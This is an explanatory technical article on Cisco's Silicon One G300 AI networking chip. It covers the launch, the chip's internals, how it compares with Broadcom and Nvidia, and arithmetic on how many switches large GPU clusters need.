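# Cisco's Silicon One G300: the AI networking chip launched against Nvidia and Broadcom

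## What Cisco announced and what a network chip does in an AI data center

The Silicon One G300 is a switch chip, the processor inside a network switch that reads each arriving piece of data and sends it out of the right port. Cisco, the American maker of networking equipment, presented it on 10 February 2026 at the Cisco Live conference in Amsterdam. One G300 can carry 102.4 terabits per second (Tbps; a terabit is a trillion bits) in each direction at once. Cisco designed it for data centers that train and run artificial intelligence, where thousands of processors work on a single task and must keep exchanging results. Broadcom's Tomahawk chips and Nvidia's Spectrum-X line compete in the same market.

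### The launch in Amsterdam

Cisco (2026) announced the chip together with machines that use it. These belong to two existing product lines, the N9000 and the 8000, and customers can order them with air or liquid cooling. Cisco also introduced new optical modules, which plug into a port and turn electrical signals into light for a glass fiber. One runs at 1.6 Tbps, and another runs at 800 gigabits per second (Gbps) and saves power. The company also added machines built on the P200, an older related chip, and extended Nexus One, its software for managing data center networks.

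Cisco aimed these products at almost everyone who builds AI data centers: hyperscalers (the very large cloud companies), neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI computing), telecom operators, governments building their own clouds, and ordinary enterprises. It mainly argued that a better network lets the expensive processors finish their work sooner, by 28 percent in its simulations.

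Very little of this was on sale that day. Customers could get the software development kit immediately, to write and test their network software before the hardware arrived. Cisco said in a blog post on the launch that it was targeting the second half of 2026 for the first complete systems. In the release, it said only that the chip, systems and optics would ship "this year", and it added a disclaimer that many of the products were still in development and that dates could change.

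### Packets, ports, switches and routers

A computer sending a file across a network cuts the data into packets, commonly of up to 1,500 bytes, and puts a header with the sender's and receiver's addresses in front of each one. All the packets of one exchange between two programs make up a flow. A gigabyte takes roughly 670,000 packets, which can all belong to a single flow.

Packets leave a server through its network interface card (NIC), the device that connects a server or a GPU to the network. GPUs (graphics processing units) do most AI computing. A cable runs from the NIC to a port on a switch. When a packet comes in, the switch chip reads the header, looks up the destination in a table and sends the packet out through the port that leads there. If other packets are already waiting for that port, the chip holds the new one in a small memory called the buffer. If the buffer is full, the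 chip drops the packet and the sender has to transmit it again.

The G300 forwards packets between up to 512 ports. According to Cisco's data sheet (2026), a builder can configure the chip as 64 ports of 1.6 Tbps, and its 512 data lanes also allow 512 ports of 200 Gbps. Both configurations total 102.4 Tbps. With 1,500-byte packets, a fully loaded chip makes about 8.5 billion forwarding decisions per second.

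A switch traditionally moves packets among machines on one network, while a router connects separate networks and finds a path across them, for example from an office to a website on another continent. A router therefore needs larger address tables. It also needs deeper buffers, because over long distances more data is already in transit before a signal of trouble at the far end can reach the sender.

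The distinction between switches and routers has become less clear in current equipment. Cisco describes the G300 as a switching processor, but the chip's data sheet lists many routing functions. An older data sheet for Cisco's 8000 line shows a similar overlap. It lists the full set of routing features for both the 8200 branch and the 8100 branch, but the 8200 has large buffers and tables, while the 8100, which is designed for data centers, has smaller ones.

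### Why some reports spoke of "a chip and a router"

That overlap probably explains why news reports differed on whether the new machines were routers or switches. A Reuters story, published by Business Recorder as *Cisco unveils new AI networking chip, taking on Broadcom and Nvidia* (2026), said Cisco had launched "a new chip and router" but did not name the router. Techzine's *Silicon One is the engine under the hood of Cisco’s AI story* also said Cisco was upgrading its 8000 series of routers with the G300. TechTarget's *Cisco G300 AI network chip, AgenticOps parry Broadcom, HPE* instead described both new machines, the N9364-SG3 in the N9000 line and the Cisco 8132 in the 8000 line, as switches.

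The 8000 line began as a family of routers. Cisco (2019) introduced it as "carrier class", meant for telecom operators and large web companies. The 8100 branch later moved into data centers and was used for switching, but its products were still called routers for some time. One edition of their data sheet was titled "Cisco 8100 Series Routers" (Cisco, 2025). On 3 October 2025, Cisco changed "Routers" in the title to "Switches" but left the word "routers" in several sentences of the text (Cisco, 2025).

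The Cisco 8132's number places it in the same branch. Reuters therefore most likely meant the 8000 machine with the G300 inside, which customers will use as a switch. The one other candidate is the Cisco 8223, a full router built on the P200 chip. Cisco widened the router's choice of operating systems on the day of the G300 launch, but the router had been on the market since October 2025, so "new" fits it poorly.

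### One training step, and the wait for the slowest

Companies build special switches for AI because of how GPUs divide the work of training a model. In the simplest arrangement, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own portion of the training examples. This produces a list of corrections, one for each adjustable number in the model. The lists differ because the examples do. Before the next step can start, the GPUs must add all the lists together and every GPU must receive the sum, or the copies of the model would drift apart.

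This exchange is a collective operation, which means that every GPU in a group takes part and the operation ends only when the slowest has finished. The type that adds the GPUs' lists together and gives each GPU the total is called all-reduce. One common way to do this is to arrange the GPUs in a ring, with each sending data only to its neighbor.

In this example, four GPUs each split their list into four parts, a, b, c and d. In the table, a₁ is part a as GPU 1 computed it. In the first three rounds, each GPU adds its own version to the part it receives before passing the sum on.

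| Round | GPU 1 sends to 2 | GPU 2 sends to 3 | GPU 3 sends to 4 | GPU 4 sends to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ | b₂ | c₃ | d₄ |
| 2 | d₄+d₁ | a₁+a₂ | b₂+b₃ | c₃+c₄ |
| 3 | c₃+c₄+c₁ | d₄+d₁+d₂ | a₁+a₂+a₃ | b₂+b₃+b₄ |
| 4 | total of b | total of c | total of d | total of a |
| 5 | total of a | total of b | total of c | total of d |
| 6 | total of d | total of a | total of b | total of c |

After round 3, each GPU holds one finished total. For example, GPU 4 has received a₁+a₂+a₃ and adds a₄. In rounds 4 to 6, the GPUs pass these totals around until each has all four. With N GPUs, the ring takes 2(N−1) rounds, and each GPU sends 2(N−1)/N times the size of its list, or 1.5 times for four GPUs. All four links carry data in every round, so the method wastes no capacity as long as the links are equally fast.

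If each list is 8 gigabytes long and each link runs at 800 Gbps, or 100 gigabytes per second, a 2-gigabyte part crosses a link in 0.02 seconds and the six rounds take 0.12 seconds. Now suppose traffic from another job halves the speed of the path from GPU 1 to GPU 2. Each of the six parts sent over that link then takes 0.04 seconds, so the time for the whole operation doubles to 0.24 seconds, even though the other three links are working normally. The delayed participant is called a straggler, and the other GPUs sit idle while it catches up.

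In a white paper on the G300, Cisco measures this with the collective completion time (CCT), the time one collective operation takes across all the machines involved. Customers care more about the job completion time (JCT), the time the whole training job takes. If the GPUs in the example compute for 0.5 seconds between exchanges, the slow link doubles the CCT but lengthens each training step only from 0.62 to 0.74 seconds, which makes the job 19 percent longer. Real training software reduces the slowdown further by starting to exchange early results while the GPUs are still computing. The more time a job spends on communication, the more a better network can shorten it.

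The Next Platform's *Cisco Guns For InfiniBand With Silicon One G200*, from June 2023, reproduced a Cisco test that measured the damage on a somewhat larger scale, with 192 GPUs and a mix of AI jobs. On ordinary Ethernet, which assigns each flow to one path by a fixed rule, the jobs took 1.62 times as long as on a network without contention. When the switches spread the packets evenly over all paths, they took 1.01 times as long. The article also gives a speed-up of 1.33 times, but those two numbers imply 1.6. With 16 jobs competing for the network at once, ordinary Ethernet needed 1.9 times as long. These are a vendor's results for its own product, compared with the simplest form of the competing technique, but they make it credible that GPUs lose more time to contention between jobs than to the raw speed of the links.

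### Scale-up, scale-out and scale-across

An AI data center contains more than one network, and the G300 suits some better than others. Engineers sort the connections between GPUs by distance.

A scale-up network joins the GPUs within a unit about the size of a rack closely enough that software can treat them almost as one large processor. Nvidia's NVLink is the best-known example. The cables are short, speeds per GPU are highest, and delays must be tiny.

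A scale-out network connects those units across a whole data center, over tens or hundreds of meters, and may have to link a hundred thousand GPUs or more. It usually has a leaf-spine layout, in which leaf switches connect to the servers and spine switches connect the leaves, giving many equivalent paths between any two GPUs. The G300 is mainly meant for scale-out networks. Cisco's data sheet also names scale-up as a possible role, but the systems launched in February are scale-out machines.

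A scale-across network connects separate data centers, which may be in different cities because no single site had enough electric power. Light takes about half a millisecond to travel through 100 kilometers of fiber, so a warning of congestion at the far end reaches the sender about a millisecond after the data left. In that time an 800 Gbps port sends another 100 megabytes, which deep buffers have to hold. Cisco lists the P200 among its chips for links between data centers. The company also offers the G300 for some scale-across designs, but it built the P200 for this purpose.

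Paul Nicholson of market research firm IDC told TechTarget that scale-across ranked ahead of scale-up and scale-out in a survey of 500 respondents, with about a third more calling it a critical capability when they judge suppliers. The survey reflects what enterprises want, and it supports the case for the P200 more than for the G300. But cloud companies and neoclouds have driven most of the AI building boom so far, and their largest clusters are where a 102.4 Tbps chip like the G300 is worth its price.

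A front-end network runs alongside all of these and connects the servers to storage and users. The back end consists of the links that carry collective operations between GPUs. Cisco lists both as uses for the G300.

### Ethernet and InfiniBand

The devices at both ends of a cable need common rules for signals and packets. Nearly all offices and data centers use the Ethernet rules, and dozens of companies make Ethernet equipment. InfiniBand is a rival standard that became established in scientific supercomputers. Its switches send a packet only when the next device has signaled that it has room, so congestion delays packets, whereas Ethernet traditionally drops packets it has no room to hold. InfiniBand also had early support for remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a NIC write data directly into another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor.

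These qualities gave InfiniBand a head start when AI training took off, which benefited Nvidia. It had bought Mellanox, the leading maker of InfiniBand switches, for $6.9 billion in April 2020, and could sell the network together with the GPUs. The Next Platform reported in 2023 that hyperscalers used InfiniBand only reluctantly, because they wanted one kind of network with many suppliers and InfiniBand added a second kind with a single supplier.

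There is little performance evidence from that time. Nvidia said InfiniBand ran AI jobs about 20 percent faster than regular Ethernet. The Next Platform inferred that Cisco's improved Ethernet was probably in the same range, but wanted a test that kept the GPUs the same and changed only the network. Cisco acknowledged that InfiniBand works well when one job has a cluster to itself, but criticized its performance when several jobs share a cluster.

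Ethernet has since gained many of the features that made InfiniBand attractive. The G300 supports RoCE, the version of RDMA adapted for Ethernet, and its flow control signals senders to pause before a buffer overflows. Nvidia itself sells Ethernet for AI under the Spectrum-X name. Martin Lund, who runs Cisco's hardware group, told The Stack at the launch that customers will want to run different makers' AI processors side by side, and that networking therefore "has to be open". Cisco also has a commercial reason to favor Ethernet, because it does not sell such processors and can compete only where buyers choose the network separately from the GPU.

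### How Cisco came to sell chips

Cisco had designed chips for its own machines for more than 25 years before it discussed them publicly, as IT World Canada's *Cisco launches Silicon One, enters component biz* noted in 2019. Customers bought a closed box with Cisco's chip and software inside. The hyperscalers moved away from that model in the 2010s. They designed their own switches and had contract manufacturers assemble them as unbranded "white boxes". These switches used merchant silicon, meaning chips sold to other companies to build into their own switches, and Broadcom benefited most from the change.

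In March 2016 Cisco bought Leaba Semiconductor, an Israeli chip firm, for $320 million in cash, according to Fortune (2016); the Israeli outlet Ynet had put the price at $380 million. Leaba's co-founder Eyal Dagan joined Cisco through the deal. He had earlier run a line of switching and routing chips at Broadcom, according to Cisco's biography of him. Dagan went on to lead Cisco's chip development and helped present the first Silicon One chip, the Q100, on 11 December 2019.

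Before Silicon One, routing and switching had needed separate chip designs, with routing chips built for elaborate processing and switching chips for speed at low power. Cisco proposed a common architecture for both, so that engineers who know one chip in the family can work with any other. It also changed how it sold the technology, letting customers buy the bare chip, a white box or a complete Cisco system. In an interview for TechTarget's *Cisco's Silicon One networking chip targets cloud data centers*, Jonathan Davidson, then head of Cisco's business with telecom and cloud providers, said the largest data centers had been "an untouchable space for us" until that point. Facebook, Microsoft and AT&T appeared at the event and welcomed a second supplier alongside Broadcom, but none of them announced an order.

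By March 2021, some customers were buying bare chips and others whole 8000 routers, according to The Next Platform's *Cisco Fights The Merchant Network Chip Makers On Their Own Turf*, though Cisco would not name the chip buyers. Rakesh Chopra, an architect of the chip line, said the chip group had begun to run like an independent company inside Cisco and took on an outside customer only if the expected volume justified the work.

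The first chips were for routers. Cisco added switching models in October 2020, and capacity then doubled with each generation:

| Chip | Announced | Capacity | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q100 | December 2019 | 10.8 Tbps | routing |
| Q200 | October 2020 | 12.8 Tbps | routing, with a switching version |
| G100 | March 2021 | 25.6 Tbps | switching |
| G200 | June 2023 | 51.2 Tbps | switching for AI clusters |
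| P200 | October 2025 | 51.2 Tbps | routing between data centers |
| G300 | February 2026 | 102.4 Tbps | switching for AI clusters |

Cisco's first AI networking chip was the G200, not the G300, as The Stack reported. Cisco designed the G200 with AI training in mind, and for the first time its own engineers developed the SerDes, the circuits that send and receive data over the electrical lanes at the edge of a chip. When the G200 launched in June 2023, Cisco told Reuters that five of the six major cloud providers were testing it and a smaller related chip, but again did not name the providers.

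The G300 followed a little over two and a half years later, built on a newer manufacturing process from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Cisco uses the chip in its own machines and also offers it to other builders. For a hyperscaler that designs its own switches, the software kit released on launch day was the first useful part of the announcement, because its engineers could start adapting their network software months before Cisco had a finished switch to sell.

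## Inside the chip: data lanes, ports and programmable logic

A packet entering the G300 first reaches a SerDes (serializer/deserializer), which receives it as a changing voltage and recovers the bits. An Ethernet controller then finds where the packet begins and ends. The packet processor reads the header and selects the output port, and a shared memory holds the packet until that port is free. On the way out, another controller and SerDes turn the packet back into a voltage. Engineers can reprogram the packet processor after the switch is in service, but the SerDes, controllers and memory are fixed at manufacture.

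### Getting 200 Gbps through one lane

The G300 has 512 SerDes. Each one serves a lane, with one pair of wires for incoming data and another for outgoing data. A lane carries 200 Gbps each way, so the 512 lanes give the chip its 102.4 Tbps. Logic inside a chip typically runs at one or two billion steps per second, which is too slow to take in a lane's data one bit at a time. Each SerDes therefore spreads incoming bits over a hundred or more parallel wires and gathers outgoing bits back into a single stream.

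The simplest way to send bits as a voltage, called NRZ (non-return to zero), uses two levels, one for 0 and one for 1. The G300 supports NRZ for older, slower links. At full speed it uses PAM4 (four-level pulse amplitude modulation), in which each pulse carries two bits. From lowest to highest, the four levels can stand for 00, 01, 11 and 10. The lane needs only half as many pulses per second for the same data rate, but neighboring levels are a third of the full voltage range apart, so a much smaller disturbance can turn one value into another.

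Some errors always occur, and Ethernet adds extra bits that let the receiver repair them. The sender first adds one marker bit to every 256 bits of data. It then cuts the result into blocks of 514 ten-bit symbols and adds 30 check symbols to each block, enough to correct up to 15 wrong ones. To deliver 200 Gbps of data, the lane has to carry

200 Gbps × 257/256 × 544/514 = 212.5 Gbps,

or 106.25 billion pulses per second, each lasting 9.4 trillionths of a second. In the data sheet, Cisco rates the lanes at 224 Gbps, the industry's name for this class of circuit, which leaves some room above the Ethernet rate. Morgan (2026), in *Marvell Brings Radix, Low Latency, And Bandwidth To Bear With Teralynx T100*, gives the same two figures, 224 and 200, for a comparable chip from Marvell and puts the difference down to signaling overhead.

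Faster lanes are hard to build because copper weakens fast pulses more than slow ones and smears each pulse into the next. Cisco said in 2023 that the SerDes in its G200, whose lanes carry 100 Gbps, could tolerate a loss of 43 decibels between two chips, which leaves about one twenty-thousandth of the signal's power. The receiver measures the incoming voltage with an analog-to-digital converter, and digital circuits then correct for the smearing. Cisco said this loss tolerance was enough for 4-meter copper cables.

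The usable length of a copper link shrinks as speed increases. Cisco's Martin Lund told Techzine that copper that once worked over 10 meters might reach only 3 when bandwidth doubles, and 1.5 or 1 meter after further doublings. Cisco calls the G300's SerDes "long-reach", but neither the data sheet nor the launch post gives a distance or loss figure to compare with the G200's.

Marvell sees the same obstacle. *Marvell says SerDes and packaging are key hurdles in switch chip development* (Liu, 2026) reports that the company expects the next gains in switch chips to depend on faster SerDes and better packaging, the material that connects the chip to its circuit board. Cisco is already preparing for 400 Gbps lanes. *Cisco Systems scales programmable AI network capacity with new silicon* (Wheatley, 2026) reported in October that Cisco and Nvidia had presented a plug-in optical module with 16 such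 lanes. The article gives the module's capacity as 12.8 Tbps, which counts both directions. Switch chip capacity is conventionally counted in one direction, which would make it 6.4 Tbps.

Cisco has increased capacity by alternately adding lanes and making them faster. The figures below for the first four chips come from a Cisco white paper on the product family (2023).

| Chip | Lanes | Rated speed per lane | Data per lane | Capacity | Manufacturing process |
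|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q100 | 216 | 56 Gbps | 50 Gbps | 10.8 Tbps | 16 nm |
| Q200 | 256 | 56 Gbps | 50 Gbps | 12.8 Tbps | 7 nm |
| G100 | 256 | 112 Gbps | 100 Gbps | 25.6 Tbps | 7 nm |
| G200 | 512 | 112 Gbps | 100 Gbps | 51.2 Tbps | 5 nm |
| G300 | 512 | 224 Gbps | 200 Gbps | 102.4 Tbps | 3 nm |

The G300 therefore has twice the G200's capacity entirely because its lanes are faster. Cisco's documents list 512 SerDes channels for both chips, although Techzine wrote at the launch that the G300 had more. In October 2026 Cisco announced a smaller chip, the G302, for switches at the top of a server rack. It has 51.2 Tbps of capacity and uses the new 200 Gbps lanes, which works out to 256 lanes.

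### Dividing the lanes into ports

The bits go from the SerDes to an Ethernet controller, called a MAC (media access control). The controller detects the marker that opens each packet, uses a checksum at the end to test whether the contents arrived intact, and discards the packet if they did not. When a port uses several lanes, the chip must first align their streams, because bits can arrive slightly later on one lane than on another.

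The G300 has 512 of these controllers, enough to make every lane a separate port. A switch builder can also combine lanes into fewer, faster ports:

| Port speed | Lanes per port | Number of ports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 Tbps | 8 | 64 | 102.4 Tbps |
| 800 Gbps | 4 | 128 | 102.4 Tbps |
| 400 Gbps | 2 | 256 | 102.4 Tbps |
| 200 Gbps | 1 | 512 | 102.4 Tbps |
| 100 Gbps | 1 | 512 | 51.2 Tbps |

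The last row shows the effect of using slower equipment. The chip supports ports down to 10 Gbps, but each takes up a whole lane, so the rest of that lane's capacity goes unused. Previous-generation 800 Gbps modules also waste capacity. They use eight lanes at 100 Gbps each, so on a G300 they occupy as many lanes as a 1.6 Tbps port but carry half the data.

A 1,500-byte packet takes 60 nanoseconds to enter through a 200 Gbps port and 7.5 nanoseconds through a 1.6 Tbps port. Narrow ports are better for large clusters because they let each switch connect more devices, so the network can have fewer layers.

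### Reading the header and choosing an output

The packet processor first separates the header into fields, such as the destination address and the priority, and looks these up in tables. One table lists destinations, and another may hold security rules that block certain traffic. Depending on the results, the processor changes some fields, adds or removes an outer header, and assigns the packet to a queue for its output port. The packet waits in the shared memory until its turn comes. The outgoing controller then computes a new checksum, since the header may have changed, and the SerDes transmits the bits.

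Small packets are the hardest test because the chip must make a decision for each one, however little data it carries. The smallest packet Ethernet allows is 64 bytes, but it takes up 84 bytes on the wire, including the opening marker and a compulsory gap. At 102.4 Tbps, the chip would have to handle about 152 billion of these packets per second. Cisco says the G300 maintains its full rate "at small packet sizes" with all the features for AI networks running, though it does not specify how small.

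Cisco said the G200 could perform more than 435 billion table lookups per second. At full load, that allows between five and six lookups per 64-byte packet, or about a hundred per 1,500-byte packet. Most data in AI training travels in large packets, so the processor usually has plenty of time for extra features.

The G300 processes ordinary packets in a short, predictable time. For complicated packets, it also offers what Cisco calls run-to-completion processing, in which an engine works on a packet until its program finishes, however many steps that takes. According to Techzine, the engines are the same as those in the P200 router chip. This helps explain why the G300 can perform so many routing functions. A separate processor on the chip handles side tasks, such as testing links and learning which devices are behind which port.

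### A chip close to the size limit

TSMC makes the G300 with its 3-nanometer process. The number names a generation of manufacturing technology, and no part of a transistor measures 3 nanometers. The process packs logic circuits much more densely than the 5-nanometer process used for the G200, and it lowers their power use. Memory cells have hardly shrunk, however, which is a drawback for a chip that keeps its packet buffer on board. Nick Kucharewski, who runs the Silicon One business, told Techzine that the G300 is physically larger than its predecessor.

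Lund said that manufacturers cannot currently build chips significantly larger than the G300. A chip factory prints circuits by projecting a pattern onto a silicon wafer, and standard machines can expose at most 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters, at a time. Lund did not give the chip's dimensions, but the remark implies that it is close to that limit.

Large chips are also more likely to contain a manufacturing defect. If defects fall at random with a density D, the share of chips of area A that have none is about e^(−A×D). With one defect per 10 square centimeters, 65 percent of chips half the maximum size would have no defects, but only 42 percent of chips at the full size. Designers can compensate for some defects by including spare parts. Morgan counted the SerDes blocks in a photograph of Marvell's T100 chip and estimated that it has 608 lanes for the 512 it needs, so that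 a chip with some faulty lanes can still be sold.

The edges are crowded too. On the T100, the SerDes form a ring around the packet engines and memory. A chip of the maximum size has a perimeter of 118 millimeters, which leaves 0.23 millimeters for each of 512 lanes in a single row. Doubling a chip's area lengthens its perimeter by only about 40 percent, so designers run out of room for lanes before they run out of room for logic.

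Chip designers can get around both limits by putting the SerDes on chiplets, which are small, separate pieces of silicon next to the main one. Marvell decided against this for the T100, and its switching head, Rishi Chugh, told Morgan that a single piece uses 25 percent less power. Cisco appears to have made the same choice, since it describes the G300's SerDes as integrated on the chip. The next doubling of capacity will be harder to fit on one piece of silicon unless the lanes get faster again.

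### Changing the program after installation

Engineers program the packet processor in a language called P4, short for "Programming Protocol-independent Packet Processors". A P4 program defines which fields a packet header contains, how to find them, which tables to search and what to do with each result. On a fixed-function chip, most of these decisions are built into the circuitry.

Suppose a new protocol places a path number in two bytes that older chips ignore. On a programmable chip, an engineer adds the field to the program, tells the processor where to find it and writes a table that picks an output port based on its value. Cisco's tools compile the program and generate the commands that the switch's operating system needs to fill the new table. The engineer can test all of this on a simulated chip before loading it onto real switches.

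Cisco calls this ability Adaptive Packet Processing. A program can change how the chip reads and rewrites headers, how it selects paths and what it measures, but it cannot add lanes, make them faster, enlarge the memory or replace the error-correcting code on the wire. The number of lookups per second is also fixed, so a program that needs too many per packet will slow the chip down.

Programmability helps operators most when they mix old and new equipment. A cluster that grows over several years contains switches of different generations, and if the older ones lack a feature, the operator may have to turn it off on the new ones. Kucharewski named path selection as a likely candidate for later upgrades, because the best method depends on the state of the technology. Sameh Boujelbene, an analyst at the market research firm Dell'Oro, told TechTarget that programmability also lets buyers use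 one hardware design in several parts of the network, which simplifies operations.

Cisco's main evidence is an upgrade of the G200. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group that adapts Ethernet for AI and scientific computing, published version 1.0 of its specification in 2025, two years after the G200's launch. Cisco says it has implemented the specification on the G200 without making a new version of the chip. It says it also added custom path selection for customers and a tool that traces individual flows to find faults.

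The claim is plausible, partly because Ultra Ethernet requires much less of switches than of NICs. The specification mainly changes how the two ends of a connection send data over many paths and recover lost packets, which the NIC handles. One optional task for switches is packet trimming. When the buffer is full, the switch cuts off a packet's contents and forwards the header, so the receiver can detect the loss at once. Cisco's current G200 data sheet (2026) lists packet trimming "with recycle". This probably means that a trimmed packet passes through the processor a second time, which would use some of the processor's capacity.

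Other optional parts of Ultra Ethernet are harder to add later. One lets two neighboring devices resend damaged packets between themselves. The Ethernet controllers handle this, and a P4 program does not normally reach them. Cisco's post does not list which options the G200 supports, so a buyer who needs a particular one would have to ask.

### What programmability costs

Programmable logic takes more silicon and power than fixed circuits. A fixed circuit contains only the steps its designers chose, with short wires between them. A programmable one also needs memory for its instructions, connections that can carry any header field to any table, and arithmetic units general enough for tasks not yet foreseen. Much of this goes unused at any given moment. On a chip near the maximum size, it also takes space that could have gone to packet memory.

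Cisco replies that its design is both flexible and efficient, but its comparisons do not isolate flexibility's effect on efficiency. In the G100 data sheet, Cisco attributes the chip's efficiency partly to its 7-nanometer process, which a maker of fixed-function chips could also use. Cisco said the G200 was more than twice as power-efficient as the G100, but the G200 was also made on a newer process. Cisco claims the P200 uses the least power of any 51.2 Tbps chip with deep buffers, but there are few such chips.

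According to SiliconANGLE's *Programmable networking chip startup Xsight Labs raises $300M* (2026), the Israeli company Xsight Labs sells a programmable 12.8 Tbps switch that draws less than 200 watts, which it says is 40 percent below other switches of that capacity. This is somewhat better evidence that a programmable switch can be power-efficient, but chips of that capacity have been around for years (Cisco's own dates from 2020), and a newer design should use less power whether or not it is programmable.

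A fair test would compare two chips with the same capacity and manufacturing process, one programmable and one fixed. Cisco's data sheet for the G300 does not give the chip's power draw, but a rough calculation suggests that power is the weaker part of the objection. If a G300 uses half its capacity to connect GPUs at 800 Gbps each, it serves 64 of them. At about 2 kilowatts per GPU, including the surrounding equipment, they draw 128 kilowatts. Even if programmability added 50 watts to the chip, that would be 0.04 percent of the total, and a single upgrade that kept the GPUs slightly busier would offset it. The lost chip space is harder to dismiss, particularly for a hyperscaler that replaces its switches every few years and would seldom need to reprogram them.

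## How many switches a large cluster needs

Cisco says the G300's 512 ports let operators build large clusters with far fewer switches. Brinkmann and Söldner report in *Cisco: New 102.4 Tbit/s Switching Chip Silicon One G300 for AI Data Centers* that connecting 128,000 GPUs takes 750 switches, compared with 2,500 for the previous generation. Both numbers follow from simple arithmetic about leaf-spine networks, which also shows when the saving shrinks.

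### Counting ports

Suppose every switch has k ports and every GPU has one link of the same speed as those ports. For all of a leaf's GPUs to send to other leaves at full speed at once, the leaf needs as many links to spines as to GPUs, so it connects k/2 GPUs to k/2 spines. Each spine uses one port per leaf, so the network can have at most k leaves and k × k/2 = k²/2 GPUs.

At that size there are k leaves and k/2 spines, for a total of 3k/2 switches, or 3/k per GPU. Counting ports gives the same answer faster. Each GPU uses three switch ports: one leaf port facing the GPU, one leaf port facing the spines, and one spine port. *Automated Design of Two-Layer Fat-Tree Networks* (2013) uses this count to estimate a network's cost from the price per port, and gives a count of five ports for three layers.

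A three-layer network joins many smaller two-layer networks, called pods, through a set of top switches. Each pod has k/2 leaves and k/2 middle switches and serves k²/4 GPUs. A top switch has k ports, one for each pod, so the network can have up to k pods and k³/4 GPUs. *FatPaths* (2019), a study of routing in supercomputers and data centers, gives the same limit and counts 5k²/4 switches in total, or 5/k per GPU.

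The clusters that Cisco simulated for its G300 white paper fit the formula. One has 8,192 GPUs with 400 Gbps links, a speed at which the chip has 256 ports. Cisco used 64 leaf switches and 32 spine switches, for a total of 96, which equals 3 × 8,192 / 256.

### Where 750 and 2,500 come from

At 200 Gbps per port the G300 has k = 512, so two layers can serve up to 131,072 GPUs. For 128,000 GPUs the network needs

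3 × 128,000 / 512 = 750 switches.

A 51.2 Tbps chip has only 256 ports at that speed. Two layers of it stop at 32,768 GPUs, so the builder has to add a third:

5 × 128,000 / 256 = 2,500 switches.

Doubling the chip's capacity would by itself have cut the number of switches from 2,500 to 1,250. The further drop to 750 comes from removing a layer of switches. A cluster of 30,000 GPUs fits into two layers with either chip, so the G300 only halves the count, from 352 to 176.

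The calculation works only if each GPU has a single 200 Gbps link. Broadcom made the same comparison for its 102.4 Tbps chip, the Tomahawk 6. In The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs*, Broadcom's Peter Del Vecchio explained that the example used one 200 Gbps link per endpoint and that 800 Gbps would take four times as many switches. Gazettabyte, which also interviewed Del Vecchio, noted that 200 Gbps may be too little for the latest AI processors. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes training clusters at OpenAI and Microsoft in which Nvidia's GB200 processors have 800 Gbps NICs.

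Faster links leave each switch with fewer ports, so the network needs more layers. A fourth layer raises the number of switches per GPU to 7/k, where k is the number of ports per switch. The table gives the number of switches for 128,000 GPUs in a single network.

| Speed per GPU | With the G300 | With a 51.2 Tbps chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Gbps | 750 (two layers) | 2,500 (three layers) | 3.3 |
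| 400 Gbps | 2,500 (three layers) | 5,000 (three layers) | 2 |
| 800 Gbps | 5,000 (three layers) | 14,000 (four layers) | 2.8 |

At 400 Gbps the G300 no longer saves a layer, and its advantage falls to a factor of two, which any doubling of capacity would bring. At 800 Gbps it saves a layer again, but the operator still has to buy 5,000 switches.

### One system in place of six

Cisco also said at the launch that one G300 system offers bandwidth that previously took six. Two 51.2 Tbps switches are not enough, even though they total 102.4 Tbps. They cannot pass all their traffic to each other, because every port that links them is unavailable to the GPUs.

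A G300 switch can have 128 ports of 800 Gbps, while a switch with the older chip has 64. Getting 128 usable ports from the older chip takes six switches. Four are leaf switches, each with 32 ports facing outward and 32 linked to two spine switches. Each leaf has 16 links to each spine, which fills all the spine ports. The six switches have a combined capacity of 307.2 Tbps, and they use two-thirds of it to connect to one another.

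The Next Platform describes this as the standard gain from every doubling of switch capacity, so it applies equally to Broadcom's chip. Cisco also uses the six-switch arrangement as the baseline for its energy comparison. The claim is correct for a buyer who needs one large switch with full speed between any two ports, but a buyer replacing leaf switches in an existing two-layer network needs one new switch for every two old ones.

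Removing a layer also reduces the number of switches by a smaller factor as networks get bigger. Going from two layers to one divides the number by 6, from three to two by 3.3, and from four to three by 2.8. Cisco's six-to-one figure is the most favorable case and describes a network small enough to need only a single switch.

### Splitting the network into planes

An operator can keep two layers at 800 Gbps per GPU by splitting each GPU's connection into several slower links and running each link to a separate leaf-spine network. Each of these networks is called a plane and has its own switches. With four planes, an 800 Gbps NIC has one 200 Gbps link to each, so each G300 has its full 512 ports and two layers again reach 131,072 GPUs. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) describes this four-way split for Nvidia's products and gives the same reach, about 128,000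 endpoints.

Smaller chips can do this too. The G200 can run its 512 lanes as separate 100 Gbps ports, according to Cisco's data sheet. Araujo and colleagues calculate that with 51.2 Tbps switches and 800 Gbps NICs, a single network with three layers of switches can connect only 65,536 GPUs, while a network split into eight 100 Gbps planes can connect 131,072 with two layers. They have put four-plane and eight-plane clusters into service, and OpenAI has trained its recent models on them.

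This changes what the G300 is worth. These are the totals for 128,000 GPUs when both chips use planes and two layers:

| Speed per GPU | G300, planes of 200 Gbps | 51.2 Tbps chip, planes of 100 Gbps |
|---|---|---|
| 200 Gbps | 750 (one plane) | 1,500 (two planes) |
| 400 Gbps | 1,500 (two planes) | 3,000 (four planes) |
| 800 Gbps | 3,000 (four planes) | 6,000 (eight planes) |

The G300 needs half as many switches in every row. In Cisco's own example, the older generation could use 1,500 switches instead of 2,500 if the NICs can split their traffic. Compared with a competitor's well-built planes, the new chip therefore offers only double the capacity and half as many planes to cable and manage.

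Cisco acknowledges that planes let 51.2 Tbps switches reach very large clusters, but says they "significantly" raise costs because each plane needs its own switches and links. The claim about switches is misleading. Halving the speed of each link doubles the number of ports on every switch, so each plane needs half as many switches, but there are twice as many planes. The total number of switches stays the same if the number of layers doesn't change, and falls if the extra ports make a layer unnecessary. The G300 also needs planes to serve more than 32,768 GPUs at 400 Gbps in two layers.

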